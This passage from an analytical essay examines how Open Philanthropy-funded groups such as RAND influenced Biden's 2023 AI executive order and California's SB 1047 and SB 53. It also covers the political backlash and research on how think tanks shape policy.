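RAND had a more direct part in President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on October 30, 2023. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the section on safety and security. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a September 2024 letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, by then RAND's president (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, but that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked.

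Cruz claimed that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. Both texts are public. The table compares Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) with the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | The executive order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Owners must report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; planned customer checks cover foreign users |
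| Developers should protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above 10²⁶ operations must report how they protect their models |
| Independent assessors should test these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must report their own test results; no power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | No safe harbor in the section on frontier models |
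| Sellers of synthetic DNA should check their customers and screen orders (two recommendations) | Screening becomes a condition of federal research funding |

Cruz was right that the two texts cover many of the same subjects, but the order is much weaker. Alstott wanted a system that could stop a dangerous release, while the order mostly required reports. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies. A licensing system would have needed legislation from Congress.

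The order's threshold for clusters was also higher. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in AI training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them, ten times Alstott's figure, to reach the threshold of 10²⁰.

The number 10²⁶ is the closest match between the texts, and together with RAND's own account it puts the evidence on the fourth rung. But Alstott testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order, which was so long that the White House must already have been drafting it. Alstott had also worked at the White House. He might have given officials the number, or he might have publicly recommended something they already planned.

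Two of the three witnesses at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing *Advanced Technology* (2023) came from RAND and CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. This is a rare public statement about a grantee's effect on a politician, but it concerns his fears rather than a decision he made.

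The evidence doesn't show that Biden's executive order on AI as a whole depended on RAND's help. ChatGPT had made AI a political priority, and leading companies had already given the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, so Biden would very likely have issued some order anyway. RAND's help may have mattered more for particular provisions, such as the requirement to report large computing clusters, which few people other than specialists were thinking about.

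Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order, too late for the money to have paid for much of the drafting. The $5.5 million it gave in April could have paid for some of it, but the public accounts don't show whose money covered the staff's time.

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that agencies completed all of the more than one hundred actions the order required in its first year. But Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day, so he wasn't necessarily rejecting RAND's work, although Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the AI order specifically.

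Some of its ideas returned in 2026. By May, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) was describing a "head-spinning policy pirouette", and on June 2 Trump signed an order that included several similar tasks. The new order deals mainly with cybersecurity. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies may choose to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model that spring explains this reversal better than anything RAND wrote in 2023, though officials may have acted faster because agencies had done similar work before.

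### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Of the three cases, California's SB 53 has the weakest connection to Open Philanthropy. It grew out of SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of that bill's sponsors. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps write it.) Open Philanthropy had given the center itself $5.2 million in late 2022, before SB 1047 existed.

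SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models and fined developers whose models did serious harm. The technology industry fought it, and Nancy Pelosi and other federal politicians from California shared the industry's concerns, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in high-risk settings. He then asked a group of experts for a better approach.

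The experts published their report in June 2025. In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 into a transparency law based on their recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom had convened the experts in response to SB 1047, so the failed bill helped produce SB 53. This is the best evidence for the fifth rung in any of the three cases, but it applies to SB 1047's supporters as a group, and they got a much weaker law than they wanted.

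The three sponsors of SB 53 were the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, a youth-led nonprofit. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits all three, along with Wiener, with a "multi-year campaign". A sponsor has an interest in claiming credit, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) also lists the three as sponsors. They probably had some influence on the text.

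The committee's analysis of SB 53 doesn't identify who funded the bill's sponsors. Berger and Oehlsen named the bill among the work they valued but didn't say whether Open Philanthropy had funded any of the work on it. The funder's clearest link to the law is through LawAI, a grantee that sent comments to Newsom's experts. This evidence doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's grants affected the law.

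AI companies had at least as much influence on the final law. Wiener's office said the bill turned their existing voluntary commitments into legal duties, according to Senator Scott Wiener. Anthropic supported it before it passed, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Lawmakers also made several cuts to satisfy opponents:

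- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million in computing could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first offense. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributed the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. By the ladder's standard, the law's opponents also got their changes adopted.

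SB 53 is still in force, and New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53's future is less certain, because Trump issued an order in December 2025 calling for a national AI framework (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on required independent checks and kill switches, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Both ideas had been in SB 1047.

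Outsiders will have little evidence of what the law has changed until the state's emergency office sends the legislature its first anonymized summary of safety incidents, due by January 1, 2027. The Carnegie report on the law's implementation, by Ziosi and colleagues, is well informed, but its 13 writers are close to the subject. Two now work at Coefficient Giving, two work at GovAI, a Coefficient Giving grantee, and one has joined the emergency office.

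### Backlash and a narrower debate

Influencing policy can also damage the cause it is meant to help. Cruz presented RAND's work on the order as part of a plan to control speech, and demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. He later led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI. RAND was an easy target for him because it was close to the Biden White House and funded by a large Democratic donor.

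But Open Philanthropy's grants can't explain most of the opposition. AI investors had their own reasons to spend more than $100 million fighting strict rules, and Cruz had his own objections to regulation. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state laws suggests that the backlash had limits, even among Republicans. The grants may have made safety policy look more partisan, but that probably did less harm than having no prepared experts would have done when Congress and the White House wanted advice.

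Critics also worry that the money narrowed the debate. Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who investigated RAND, said Open Philanthropy's money was hard for think tanks to refuse. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reports that he had found policy experts who doubted the existential risks reluctant to say so on the record. Politico also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about RAND's AI work. The recording is good evidence of unease at RAND, though it also shows that staff could raise objections with colleagues.

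Bordelon said in 2023 that there wasn't enough evidence for some fears about frontier AI. That objection is weaker now, because Ziosi and colleagues report that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

### Evaluations and research on think tanks

No systematic evaluation of the AI governance program appears to be public. Berger and Oehlsen explain the funder's strategy and list work they value, but they don't measure its results. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that he presumed each helpful piece of work had made a very small difference. Open Philanthropy has published a study of the Nunn-Lugar Act that examined whether the law would have passed without the foundations' report, but it has not published a similar study of CSET or RAND.

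Social scientists have had the same trouble measuring influence, but some of their findings are relevant here. The political scientist Andrew Rich argued in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) that research is most likely to influence policy early, while an issue is taking shape, and that politicians later use it mostly to defend positions they already hold. Rich's argument fits the chip controls, since CSET published its main studies before the government had settled on a policy. It also supports Open Philanthropy's decision to fund experts years before Congress wanted them.

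Money seems to have less influence on policy than critics fear. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources often failed to get its way, largely because existing policy is so hard to change. This should reassure people who worry about one rich donor, though it is less encouraging for a donor who wants new laws.

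The clearest evidence that research can change policy comes from a randomized experiment in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' cities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than the other cities in the experiment. The three American cases have no comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. But reminder letters are cheap and few people oppose them, so a license for frontier models would be much harder to get adopted.

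A funder could run a randomized experiment in Congress, though not in the White House. If more congressional offices wanted a briefing or a fellow than a grantee could supply, the grantee could choose by lottery which offices went first, and researchers could compare what the two groups did over the next year. Staff talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the offices still waiting, and the comparison would understate it.

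Coefficient Giving could pay researchers with no ties to its grantees to compare dated drafts of a single rule and interview officials in confidence. A $500,000 study would cost less than 0.5% of what the governance team directed in 2025. Many of the people who wrote the 2022 controls and the 2023 order left government in January 2025 and can speak more freely now, but over time they will forget more about who suggested what.
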